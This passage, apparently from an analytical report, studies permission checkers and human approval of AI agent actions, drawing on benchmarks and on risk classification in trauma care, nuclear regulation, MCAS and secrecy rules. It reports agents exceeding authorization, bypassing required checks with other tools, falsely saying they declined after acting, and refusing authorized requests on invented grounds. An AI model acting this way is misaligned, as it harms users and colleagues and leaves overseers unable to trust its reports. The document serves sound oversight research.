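Many of the approvals in AmPermBench may not be cases of judging a doubtful action less serious than it is. The user asked for the deletion of artifacts from certain tickets, and the agent proposed deleting artifacts from those tickets. A checker given only this information did not underrate any evidence by approving the action, because the rule it broke appeared only in the answer key.

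The opposing argument is that a gap in the request is evidence. The user did not say whose artifacts could be deleted, so a careful checker would treat permission to delete a colleague's files as unknown. Anthropic's rule that the agent's own choices are unauthorized by default supports this argument. Yet in one run with the original requests, Codex's checker rated 74 of the 84 unauthorized actions as sufficiently authorized. The requests did not justify such confident ratings, even if "forbidden" would have been equally unjustified.

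Missing information explains why a checker can't tell the two kinds of action apart, but not why its errors lean toward approval. *SudoBench* (2026) measured this lean in agents by pairing each authorized request with an unauthorized one. Without information about permissions, the two requests looked identical to the model. Models carried out both requests in 55.2% of pairs and neither in 34.4%. They got both right in only 5.8%, about what random variation would produce.

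*Same Action, Different Justification* reports a similar tendency among models that judge irreversible actions. Each pair of cases ended in the same action, but only one case had valid permission. Judges that saw only the action scored near zero when the answer depended on how one party had passed permission to another. When nobody could verify that chain of permission, they mostly erred by allowing the action.

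Leaning toward approval is reasonable for routine work, where almost every action is harmless. It understates the risk when the possible loss is large enough that even a small doubt justifies a review. The AmPermBench approvals therefore reflect both missing information and a tendency to approve doubtful actions, and the miss rate alone can't show how much each contributes.

Models also err in the other direction. When *SudoBench* supplied the permission information, they still refused some authorized requests, sometimes only because the data was sensitive. In other cases, they claimed that an authorization was missing, with no basis in the information they had received.

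### Vague consent taken as consent

Anthropic's account of its checker's misses is better evidence that doubtful cases are judged less serious than they are, because the checker had usually identified the danger. It then treated a vague request as permission, or the user's approval of one action as covering a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions to prevent this but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The evidence is limited to about nine misses.

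Some models handle permission well when the evidence for it is explicit. For *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which the action stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes. A refund, for example, is allowed while the agent holds a valid delegation and forbidden after someone revokes it. Three security specialists labeled the cases. Of the eight reviewers tested, two got all 160 test cases right. But one general model approved 58 of the 80 forbidden actions, and a filter trained to detect harmful content approved 72.

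A checker that can read a formal delegation may still struggle with "clean up the PR", because it has to decide how much the user has consented to. In a fail-closed system, consent would cover only the operations and objects that the user's words clearly include, so rewriting a shared history would need a new request.

### Low risk outweighing weak permission

Yang and colleagues recorded how Codex's checker rated the authorization and risk of the 84 unauthorized actions, both with the original requests and with the scope stated.

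| Codex's ratings | Original request: approved | Original request: blocked | Scope stated: approved | Scope stated: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient authorization | 74 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Weak authorization, medium risk | 3 | 0 | 16 | 14 |
| Weak authorization, high risk | 0 | 7 | 0 | 46 |
| No authorization rating, high risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With the original requests, nearly all the misses came from the authorization rating. Stating the scope largely fixed that, and the checker then rated 76 of the 84 actions as weakly authorized. But it still approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk, and those made up most of the 22 remaining misses.

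A keyword search of the checker's explanations found that 15 of the 16 mentioned that the action was reversible, limited in scope or small in scale. OpenAI's published policy allows these approvals, even though the checker found that the user probably hadn't permitted the action, because the authorization requirement doesn't apply to actions rated medium risk.

Some of these approvals may be sensible if judged only by expected harm. If the user can restore a deleted file in a minute, the expected harm is small even when the deletion was unauthorized. But the decision then depends on the checker's estimate of the damage, which may be wrong. A file can be easy to restore in principle but have no backup. The checker may also overlook the harm to a colleague who needs the file before anyone notices it is gone.

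One remedy would be to block every action with weak authorization, whatever its risk. In this test, that would have stopped all 16. But the table covers only unauthorized actions, so it doesn't show how many authorized ones this rule would block.

### Agents that see the risk and act anyway

The first two mechanisms affect checkers. Agents can also recognize a risk and go ahead anyway, so an agent's stated caution is not a reliable trigger for review.

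Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, compared what models know with what they do. They collected 328 records of agents taking risky actions in simulated tasks and turned each record into three tests:

- In the knowledge test, the model read a short description of the situation and said whether the action was risky. Every model was right more than 98% of the time.
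- In the identification test, the model read the full record of the agent's work and answered the same question. The models were right 78.2% of the time on average.
- In the execution test, the model took over as the agent just before the risky step. The models acted safely in only 4.8% to 25.6% of cases.

The gap between the first and last tests comes partly from the method. Every case was risky, so a model that called everything dangerous would have scored perfectly on the first two tests. The execution test was also selective, because it used situations in which agents had already gone wrong. The models, which date from 2023 to early 2025, are now old. But the study supports using a separate checker. When the same model reviewed the agent's proposed actions in a separate role, working from a short summary of the situation, the average rate of safe behavior rose from 14% to 69%.

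Later tests suggest that agents fail to notice a risk more often than they knowingly take one. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 263 risky skills from public marketplaces. A skill is a package of instructions and code that teaches an agent a task, and these contained hidden hazards such as leaking data or expanding the agent's permissions. Across 15 combinations of agent software and model, agents took an unsafe action without mentioning any risk in 13% to 49% of runs. In another 2% to 8%, they mentioned the risk but went ahead, or warned the user only afterward.

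On average, the agent had mentioned the risk in about 15% of unsafe runs. The share was about 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, one of the safest combinations. As models get better at spotting risks, knowing violations may make up a larger share of the remaining failures even if they don't become more common.

Agents also did worse when the danger depended on context. The share of runs with an unsafe action rose from 22.0% for plainly malicious skills to 35.6% for skills that are safe only with the right permission. Warnings fell from 62.9% to 51.4%.

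*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they should. It contains 263 pairs of tasks. The two versions in each pair differ by a single change, which makes one of them a task the agent should refuse or ask about. The best of 17 models handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only during the work, for example in a tool's reply. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had already received that information and continued anyway. This doesn't prove that the agent recognized the information as a reason to stop.

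That explanation is less plausible in other cases. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each transferred $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying the transfer was missing. Claude Opus 4.7 used another tool to get around a required check. In 115 runs, 2.6% of the total, the agent said it had declined the task although it had already acted or delivered the result. A system that decided what to review by reading the agent's final message would have classified those runs as safe.

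Possible damage seems to have little effect on an agent's decision to act. Models correctly held back in 58.5% of the AgentAbstain tasks that would have changed something and in 61.8% of those that only asked for information. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by describing the same operation either as a contained change or as an irreversible one on a shared system. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs with the contained version and 64.0% with the irreversible one. Outright refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%.

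The same agents did ask more questions as the target became vaguer, but they often guessed instead. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were fully correct when the request named one exact object, compared with 8.6% when it used the vaguest references, such as "the old one". Ji, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent something specific to ask about, while a large possible loss does not. They tested small or older models, which differed widely in how often they asked. DeepSeek V4 asked a question in 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% to 45%.

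### Why strictness can't replace the missing rule

A stricter default would reduce all of these misses, but a checker that lacks the information to tell authorized actions from unauthorized ones would block both at the same rate. Codex's checker approved 93% of unauthorized actions and blocked 10% of authorized ones. To cut its miss rate to 20% through strictness alone, it would have to block about 80% of all actions, including about 93 of the 116 authorized ones. Stating the scope achieved a similar miss rate while blocking 3% of authorized actions.

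Adding a second reviewer with the same evidence has a similar effect if either reviewer can veto an action. Jing and colleagues tested this on 1,215 permission requests from public software. The better model wrongly approved only one request. Adding a second model removed that error but blocked another 171 of the 767 legitimate requests, even though the second model had made no mistakes on the researchers' own 160 cases.

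Strict instructions to the agent can have the same drawback. Liu, Hui and colleagues wrote safety instructions based on the risk categories in their benchmark. When four models always loaded them before using a skill, the average share of runs with an unsafe action fell from 34% to 18%. On 40 harmless skills, however, the models were too defensive in 22.5% of cases. When the models could choose whether to load the instructions, they were too defensive in 1.88% of cases, but the share of unsafe runs fell only to 31%.

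The tradeoff changes if the strict default makes the agent ask the user, who may know the missing rule. For the artifact cleanup, asking "Only yours, or everyone's?" would settle what stronger models and more tool outputs could not. Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the scope is uncertain, but they did not measure how often an agent would have to ask.

A person also needs the relevant facts. Hossain and colleagues asked people to judge agents' requests with different amounts of information. With an ordinary approval prompt, participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests. With a display built around each action's consequences, they approved 29, while approvals of legitimate requests fell only from 110 to 103 of 120. Most of the improvement came from the added facts, since participants approved 39 unsafe requests when a plain chronological log gave them the same facts. The difference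 between the log and the consequence display could be due to chance. People who have the facts can still judge a doubtful case less serious than it is, as staff in aviation and nuclear power have done with ambiguous warning signs.

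## How have other fields treated doubtful cases?

Ambulance crews, nuclear plant operators, aircraft manufacturers and officials who handle secrets also have to put doubtful cases in a risk class before anyone knows the outcome. Some have done so under written rules for decades, long enough for the consequences to appear. In each field, it matters which way the rules resolve doubt, who may lower the class, what problems this has caused, and what changed afterward.

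### Injured patients

An ambulance crew at a crash has minutes to choose between the nearest hospital and a trauma center, which keeps surgeons ready around the clock. The crew can't see internal bleeding. Sending a badly injured patient to an ordinary hospital is called undertriage, the equivalent of a miss, and sending someone with bruises to a trauma center is called overtriage, the equivalent of a false block.

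The guideline announced by the American College of Surgeons (2022) sorts warning signs into a red class for high risk and a yellow class for moderate risk, and recommends a destination for each. The yellow class includes the ambulance crew's own judgment, and a crew that is concerned about a patient is advised to choose a trauma center. Doubt is therefore enough to raise the class, without proof. Doctors at the trauma center can lower it once they have examined the patient and know more than the crew did. A false alarm results in a longer drive and takes some of the trauma team's time.

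The American College of Surgeons' Committee on Trauma considers undertriage below 5% and overtriage below 35% optimal. It tolerates more overtriage because undertriaged patients face a higher risk of death, while overtriage mainly wastes staff time and money. Many hospitals miss these targets, with some reporting undertriage near 30% and others overtriage as high as 71%.

The percentages also depend on the denominator a hospital uses. Suppose 1,000 injured patients arrive, 100 of them seriously hurt, and the hospital calls its full trauma team for 200, including 70 of the seriously hurt. One method divides the number of errors of each type by the number of patients who could have suffered that error. The Cribari matrix, common in American trauma centers, divides by the number who received each level of care.

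| | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|
| Divided by patients who could have suffered the error | 30 of 100 (30%) | 130 of 900 (14%) |
| Cribari matrix | 30 of 800 (3.75%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |

The same hospital fails the 5% limit and passes the 35% limit under the first method, but the results are reversed under the second. When harmful actions are rare, a trigger that never holds an action can meet CORA's limit, and the second method would have the same weakness if applied to agents.

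### Changes to a nuclear plant

Under 10 CFR 50.59, a rule dating from 1962, the operator of an American nuclear plant can make many changes to equipment and procedures without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The operator first screens each change to see whether it could affect safety functions or the analyses behind the license. If it could, the operator evaluates the change in writing against eight criteria, such as whether it makes an accident more likely. A change that meets any of the criteria needs a license amendment, which the NRC must approve before the operator makes the change.

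Few screened changes go on to a written evaluation. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), operators carry out about 475 screenings per reactor each year, or about 49,000 nationally, but only about five written evaluations per reactor.

The rule originally required approval in doubtful cases, since an operator needed it for any change if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) changed the test to "more than a minimal increase". It also accepted industry guidance that an operator need not count a change as an increase if the uncertainty is so large that nobody can reasonably conclude that the probability has changed.

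Suppose engineers can say only that a new pump will fail between half and three times as often as the old one. Under the 1999 guidance, the operator could conclude that the probability of failure has not increased, because the range shows no clear trend. This makes review easier to avoid when engineers know less. A fail-closed rule would use the top of the range and send the change to the NRC.

The operators' main argument for the new test was that the old one required approval for too many changes. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), a draft from the industry's association, describes many applications for changes with little or no effect on the plant. Some operators withdrew beneficial changes when they learned they would need a license amendment. The strict default could therefore leave a plant with older equipment or worse procedures.

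The revised rule came with numerical limits for some cases. The Nuclear Energy Institute proposed that an accident could become up to 10% more frequent, and a malfunction up to twice as likely, before the operator needed approval. For radiation doses, the NRC limited the increase from a change to 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the legal limit.

The NRC allows smaller increases without approval as the calculated dose gets closer to the limit. In one of its examples, control room staff would receive 4 rem (a unit of radiation dose) in an accident, and the limit is 5 rem. A change that raises the dose to 4.5 rem needs approval because the allowed increase is only 0.1 rem. In another example, a change raises the calculated thyroid dose at the plant's boundary from 25 to 29 rem, and the limit is 300 rem. This change can go ahead without approval because the allowed increase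 is 27.5 rem.

A margin rule like this would also suit an agent with a spending limit, but a series of small changes can use up most of the margin without approval. Operators evaluate unrelated changes separately, and each evaluation starts from the latest calculated dose. Ten changes in a row that each used the full 10% of the remaining margin would use about 65% of the original margin, and none would need approval. The NRC limits this with a second, lower ceiling for some accidents. The RATION system handles the same problem for agents by counting actions over a whole task.

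### The San Onofre steam generators

In June 2006, Southern California Edison told the NRC that it planned to replace the four steam generators at its San Onofre plant under this rule. In a steam generator, hot radioactive water flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the clean water around them. The tubes also keep the radioactive water contained. The company expected the project to cost about $680 million. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes, up from 9,350, and weighed about 24 tons more than the old one.

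After screening, the company did a written evaluation of only three items, all of them changes in how engineers had calculated stresses and other effects. The first seven criteria concern physical changes, so the company marked them "N/A". It answered "no" to the eighth, which concerns methods, and concluded that it didn't need a license amendment. The company had already cleared the new tubes and their supports during screening, so it never tested them against the criterion on malfunctions.

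In 2009, three NRC inspectors checked a sample of the plant's paperwork, including this file. The inspector assigned to the file spent two or three days on it. He had come to the job straight from college and was on roughly his second inspection of this type. The team found no significant problems.

Operators shut down one of the two reactors on January 31, 2012, when a tube leaked after 11 months of operation. Eight of its tubes later failed pressure tests, and inspectors also found unexpected wear in the other reactor's generators. The company permanently closed both reactors in June 2013, nine years before their licenses were due to expire. The leak released no significant radiation outside the plant.

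The NRC Office of the Inspector General then examined how the change had avoided a full review. It found at least 14 changes in calculation methods that the company's screening did not list. NRC specialists who reread the file found unsupported general claims and said the 2009 inspection should have caught at least some of the problems. Because of the gaps in the file, the acting head of reactor regulation could not say whether the company had needed an amendment.

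Two of the ways doubt went unresolved also occur with agents, and the first is missing records. The rule requires approval for some departures from the methods described in a plant's safety report. San Onofre's report did not describe how engineers had modeled the flow of water and steam in the old generators, so an NRC inspector concluded that the company could not have departed from a described method. The missing description therefore counted in favor of running the new equipment, whereas the monitor Hossain and colleagues built for agents would have returned "unknown".

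The second involves applying an earlier approval too broadly. The company had switched to a different computer program for some stress calculations. The rule allows this if the NRC has approved the new method for the "intended" application. Inspectors who followed up after the leak accepted examples of "similar" applications instead, and one of them later called the inspection plan "probably flawed". The regional office defended the result by citing the NRC's approval of the program at another plant. Anthropic's checker made a comparable mistake when it treated a user's consent to one action as covering a similar one later.

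### Would a full review have found the flaw?

NRC officials disagreed about this, and the Inspector General did not resolve the disagreement. The former head of the regional office thought reviewers would have asked about the void fraction, the share of steam in the mixture flowing past the tubes. San Onofre's design allowed 95%, while no other plant exceeded 90%. His former deputy said the NRC would not have approved the design under any conditions.

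Two other officials doubted that a license review would have caught the problem. The deputy who held the regional post in 2014 blamed an error in the company's computer model. A license reviewer might have accepted the model's output without finding the error. The acting head of reactor regulation was also unsure that the analysis would have led reviewers to predict the wear. A fifth official said only that a review could have found the problem.

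The two confident officials already knew that the generators had failed, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. The team that investigated the leak provides better evidence. One member ran a separate model of the flow and found inconsistencies with the company's model. A review with an independent calculation would therefore have had a fair chance of exposing the error, while one that relied on the company's documents might have missed it. An AI checker that reads only an agent's account of its action has the same limitation.

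A review could have been worth its cost even with a modest chance of finding the flaw. By 2014, 53 of the 65 American plants with steam generators had replaced them under this rule, and a former head of reactor regulation knew of no similar trouble at the others. One failure in 53 is about 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 10%. If the loss is only the $680 million project, the expected loss per replacement is about $12.8 million, so a review with a 10% chance of catching the flaw would be worth up to $1.3 million.

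Several NRC officials would reject that calculation because the agency's job is to protect the public, and a utility's investment is the utility's own concern. By their measure, the plant shut down as designed and the harm was small. The disagreement over whether the trigger failed is therefore partly about which losses should count. Operators of agents also have to decide whose losses count when a mistake would harm a user's colleague more than the user.

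The rule stayed in place after the case. The former regional head had proposed requiring a license amendment for major parts of the reactor cooling system, but a later NRC review (2015) concluded that the existing process was still appropriate for replacing steam generators and other large components.

### The hazard class of MCAS

Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Under certain conditions, it moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down. If a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS could push it down unnecessarily. This happened before two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

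Aircraft manufacturers classify each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, based on how bad its effects would be. Like a tier, the class determines how rare the failure has to be and how thoroughly the manufacturer must analyze it.

Boeing put the loss of MCAS in the lowest of these classes, "minor". That class allowed a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and required no quantitative analysis, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It was more dangerous for MCAS to act when it shouldn't, and the US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated this failure "major" in normal flight. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the rating meant Boeing didn't have to do two detailed analyses of how individual faults combine, which are required only for hazardous and catastrophic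 failures.

Boeing rated one MCAS failure condition "hazardous", with a maximum probability of 1 in 10 million. To meet that limit, it multiplied the chance that the system would fail by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions. This allowed the system to fail as often as 1 in 10,000 times. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this approach was not standard. The 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance that the review believed was meant for choosing flight tests.

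The "major" rating also depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would take one second to recognize a problem and three more to respond. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move only about 1.1 degrees before a pilot responded. If the pilot took twice as long, it would move about 2.2 degrees, and the wheel for correcting it by hand gets harder to turn as the deviation and the aircraft's speed increase.

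The four-second figure came from instructions for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the figure for airline pilots. A NASA study had found substantially longer times for airline pilots, even when they expected the event. Yet the guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required manufacturers to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so an optimistic assumption became the default without anyone having to defend it. The Safety Board also found that Boeing's simulator tests left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

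Boeing assumed that a person would almost always catch the error, and lowered the error's class on that basis. Because of the lower class, the error received less of the analysis that might have shown the assumption was wrong. Codex's checker created a similar risk by approving unauthorized actions that it classified as reversible or minor.

The hazard classification also became outdated. Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed and later extended it to low speeds, which made it much more aggressive. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessments to reflect these changes. Stored approvals for agents carry the same risk. If a user approves a script by name and someone later rewrites it, the old approval covers the new contents.

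Boeing's own engineers made many of these judgments. The FAA had delegated a high percentage of approvals on the project to Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. The review team reported signs of undue pressure on those employees, and found that the FAA's oversight office may have had too few specialists. Separate groups at the FAA received fragments of information about MCAS. Boeing's draft manual for pilots had described MCAS, but the description was removed before the FAA's board on pilot training assessed what pilots needed to learn.

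The review team was more confident than the NRC's officials that closer scrutiny would have helped. It believed that FAA technical staff would likely have demanded a formal paper on this new use of the stabilizer if they had fully understood MCAS. It also believed that the paper would likely have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the control surface that pilots use to raise the nose. This judgment was also made in hindsight, and it depends on both steps happening as the team expected.

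The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash. The first three safety issues listed in the FAA's (2022) conclusions on the aircraft's return to service are MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands after it reset itself, and how far it could move the stabilizer.

### Doubtful secrets

American rules on government secrets have resolved doubt in both directions. Under Executive Order 12356, which President Reagan signed in 1982, an official with reasonable doubt about whether information needed to be secret had to protect it as secret. If the doubt was about the level of secrecy, the higher level applied. In both cases, an official with the authority to classify information had 30 days to decide. This is a fail-closed rule that separates the person who has the doubt from the person who may lower the classification.

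President Clinton's Executive Order 12958 reversed the default in 1995. Officials were not to classify information if there was significant doubt about the need to, and were to use the lower level if there was significant doubt about the level. President George W. Bush removed those instructions in 2003, and President Obama's Executive Order 13526 restored them in 2009. The newer default applies only to significant doubt, whereas the older one applied to any reasonable doubt, so the two are not exact opposites.

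The reversal did not end over-classification, which Congress still considered serious enough in 2010 to pass the Reducing Over-Classification Act. The new default may still have reduced it, since officials might have classified even more without the change. The government's yearly counts can't show whether it did, because they record how many classification decisions officials made, not how many were unnecessary.

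One likely reason for a weak effect is that few decisions involve a fresh judgment. Most classified documents get their markings from earlier documents or a guide, a process called derivative classification. In fiscal year 2014, the Information Security Oversight Office counted about 47,000 original decisions and 77.5 million derivative ones. An official who copies a marking has little occasion to feel doubt. Saved permissions for agents, such as a rule allowing every "git push" command, likewise apply to later cases without a fresh judgment.

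Officials also had an incentive to choose secrecy whichever order was in force. Releasing a real secret may end an official's career, but there are seldom consequences for marking a harmless memo "secret". Executive Order 13526 allows penalties for improper classification as well as for leaks, but a needless marking is much harder to notice than a leak.

### Two rules for whole AI systems

Governments now also classify AI systems by risk. In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-21, which covers federal agencies' own use of AI. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memo lists purposes that are presumed to be high-impact, such as controlling safety-critical parts of the power grid. For high-impact uses, agencies must take steps such as testing the system beforehand,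 assessing its effects and providing human oversight.

An agency can overcome the presumption by determining in writing that a listed use doesn't meet the definition. Its chief AI officer can also waive individual requirements for a particular use. The memo therefore puts doubtful uses in the higher class at first, but the agency that wants to use the system may lower its class.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar structure for private companies. It lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education and credit scoring, and treats AI systems for those uses as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a listed system escapes that class if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

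- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The exception is open to argument in other cases, because a "preparatory task" can shape the final decision. Software that ranks job applicants for a recruiter might be preparation, for example, but the recruiter may never read the applications at the bottom. (Ranking often involves profiling, which would rule out the exception.)

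The provider, usually the company that developed the system, makes the first decision. As adopted, the Act requires the provider to document its reasons before selling the system and to register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for this documentation, overrule the provider, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

The required records would show how often agencies and providers lower a system's risk class, but not how many of those decisions were wrong. If 30% of listed systems left the high-risk class, the list might be too broad or the providers might be too lenient. To tell which, an independent reviewer would have to reassess a random sample of the exempted systems.

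### Who may lower the class

The people who may lower a class often have something to gain from doing so.

| Case | Who may lower the class | What they gain or risk | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma triage | Doctors who have examined the patient | They free staff for other patients, but the patient may die if they are wrong | The hospital, using the final diagnosis |
| Nuclear plant changes | The plant's operator | It avoids the delay and cost of a license amendment | NRC inspectors, who sample files every three years |
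| MCAS | The manufacturer, with employees acting for the regulator | It avoids further analysis and delay | The FAA |
| Government secrets | The official who classified the information, or a successor or supervisor | They gain little and risk blame for a leak | Oversight officials and authorized readers who challenge a marking |
| M-25-21 | The agency that uses the system | It avoids the extra requirements | The agency's chief AI officer |
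| Article 6(3) | The system's provider | It avoids the duties for high-risk systems | National authorities |

In the nuclear and aviation cases, a lower risk class saved the company money, and the errors understated the risk. With government secrets, a lower class exposed the official to blame, and officials kept overclassifying even when the rules forbade it. This suggests that incentives can outweigh the written default. But San Onofre and the 737 MAX are well known because they went wrong, so they aren't evidence of how often companies improperly lower a class.

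A coding agent resembles a plant operator in this respect, because its training rewards it for finishing the task and a lower class lets it continue. The user also gains from fewer interruptions. A separate checker has no task to finish, but the company that builds it still decides how many false blocks customers will tolerate. Trauma triage has the safest arrangement among these cases. The first crew to see the patient can raise the class on a suspicion, and the class comes down only after someone else obtains better evidence. Under the same arrangement, an agent could send any of its own actions to review but couldn't exempt any of them.

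### Fewer cases and more time

These fields handle far fewer cases than a trigger for agents does, and they can spend much longer on each. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX almost five years before receiving it. The American nuclear industry produces about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year. An operator whose agents took 10,000 actions a day, and whose trigger held 580 of them as in the earlier example, would need about 212,000 reviews a year. Nobody can write a formal evaluation of each shell command on that scale, but a model can record a short reason for every rating.

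The San Onofre inspector had days to review a single file and still missed the gaps in it, partly because of limited training and guidance. A slower checker of agent actions will also miss problems if it lacks the relevant rule.

One advantage of the large number of agent actions is that an operator can measure its errors. The NRC had one failure among 53 plants from which to judge its rule, whereas an operator of agents can run thousands of recorded actions through a changed trigger in a day and compare the results.

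An operator of AI agents can also check far more of the cases that the trigger rated as low-risk. At the national average rate, San Onofre's two reactors would have produced about 2,850 screenings in three years, and the 2009 team looked at 15 changes that the company had screened out. If 1% of such decisions were wrong, a random sample of 15 would have only about a 14% chance of including an error. A sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance, and an operator whose agents take 10,000 actions a day could check that many every day. The people or models examining the sample would still have to recognize the error.

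## How does review quality change as the number of reviews rises?

The formulas for placing the line use a fixed catch rate for the reviewer, but that rate can change with workload. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured this for coding agents. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

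The testers stopped the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Claude Code's checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published counts imply this breakdown:

| | Checker blocked the command | Checker allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the checker allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the checker's. The commands that got past the checker were therefore harder than average for people too.

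Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who approve everything quickly may also reach the 50th prompt sooner, which could account for part of the drop.

Long sessions explain only a small part of the misses. If all the testers had performed at the early rate, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed 83%.

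### How far the result carries

Anthropic sells the checker that scored highest in this comparison, and it published the result to explain why it was making that checker the default. It did not report how often the testers or the checker stopped harmless commands in the experiment, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

The testers were also not working in their own code, so they may have read less carefully than a programmer whose own database was at risk. But the commands were plainly dangerous, and people would probably catch fewer doubtful ones, such as the deletion of a colleague's branch. The checker's 89% doesn't hold for doubtful cases either. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Code's checker missed 54% of unauthorized actions when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

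Anthropic also graded real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The users were doing their own work, so one objection to the experiment doesn't apply here. But they chose their own mode, and flagged sessions are not a random sample, so the gap may partly reflect different kinds of work.

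Independent experiments with fewer requests and more unsafe ones found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, a trip to the airport and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task.

| Experiment | Requests per person | Unsafe requests per person | Share of unsafe requests stopped |
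|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Varied, sometimes more than 50 | 1 | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 12 | 6 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 18 | 7 | 59.6% |

The order of the results in the table fits the idea that people catch less when they see more requests and fewer of them are harmful. But the experiments also used different people, tasks and prompts, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the number of requests.

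The catch rate also depends on which actions count as unsafe. In the group that reviewed every action, 88% of Yan's participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task did not require but many people would welcome. Only 21% let it post publicly that the user was traveling. If the airport call were not counted as unsafe, the group's catch rate would be about 68%.

In another of Yan's groups, a model automatically approved 8 harmless actions, leaving participants 10 requests to review, including all 7 unsafe ones. They blocked 53.9% of the unsafe actions, no better than the group with 18 requests. Even 18 requests may have been too few to cause fatigue.

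### What the prompt shows

Some reviewers miss harmful actions because the approval prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a command without enough information to judge its effect. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

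Hossain and colleagues also found that participants took longer to decide when prompts were more informative. With the ordinary prompt, they took a median of 16 seconds per decision. Adding the exact details of the call raised the catch rate from 45% to 57% and the time to 23 seconds. The display built around consequences did best, but it took 33 seconds and participants rated it as much more demanding than the ordinary prompt.

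A better prompt therefore makes each review slower. At these median times, reviewing the 580 actions held each day in the earlier example would take about 2.6 hours with the ordinary prompt and 5.3 hours with the consequence display. Participants made only 12 decisions each, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would still read the consequence display at the 500th request.

### What an approval rate can show

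In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier account. The figure excludes commands that run without a prompt because the user has turned prompts off. It is also very weak evidence about the catch rate.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. Real users refuse about 3%, far more than the 0.1% that are harmful in this example, so most of their refusals would have some other reason. Users may dislike the agent's approach or want to give it new instructions.

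If the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused ordinary prompts as often as users do, 3% of the time, then a dangerous command raised their refusal rate to 13.6%. That would mean they noticed the danger only occasionally.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This shows that they are willing to disagree with the agent, which makes habit a more plausible explanation for the 97%. But a plan sets the direction of the work, and people can reject a safe one because they want something else, so we shouldn't expect them to reject a command that lists files at the same rate.

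### Reviewers who see agent code for months

Reviewers' attention may change over months as well as during an hours-long session with a coding agent. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests written by AI agents. These reviewers wrote a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025, all for public projects with some following. Yu and colleagues divided each person's reviews, in order, into tenths and pooled the results.

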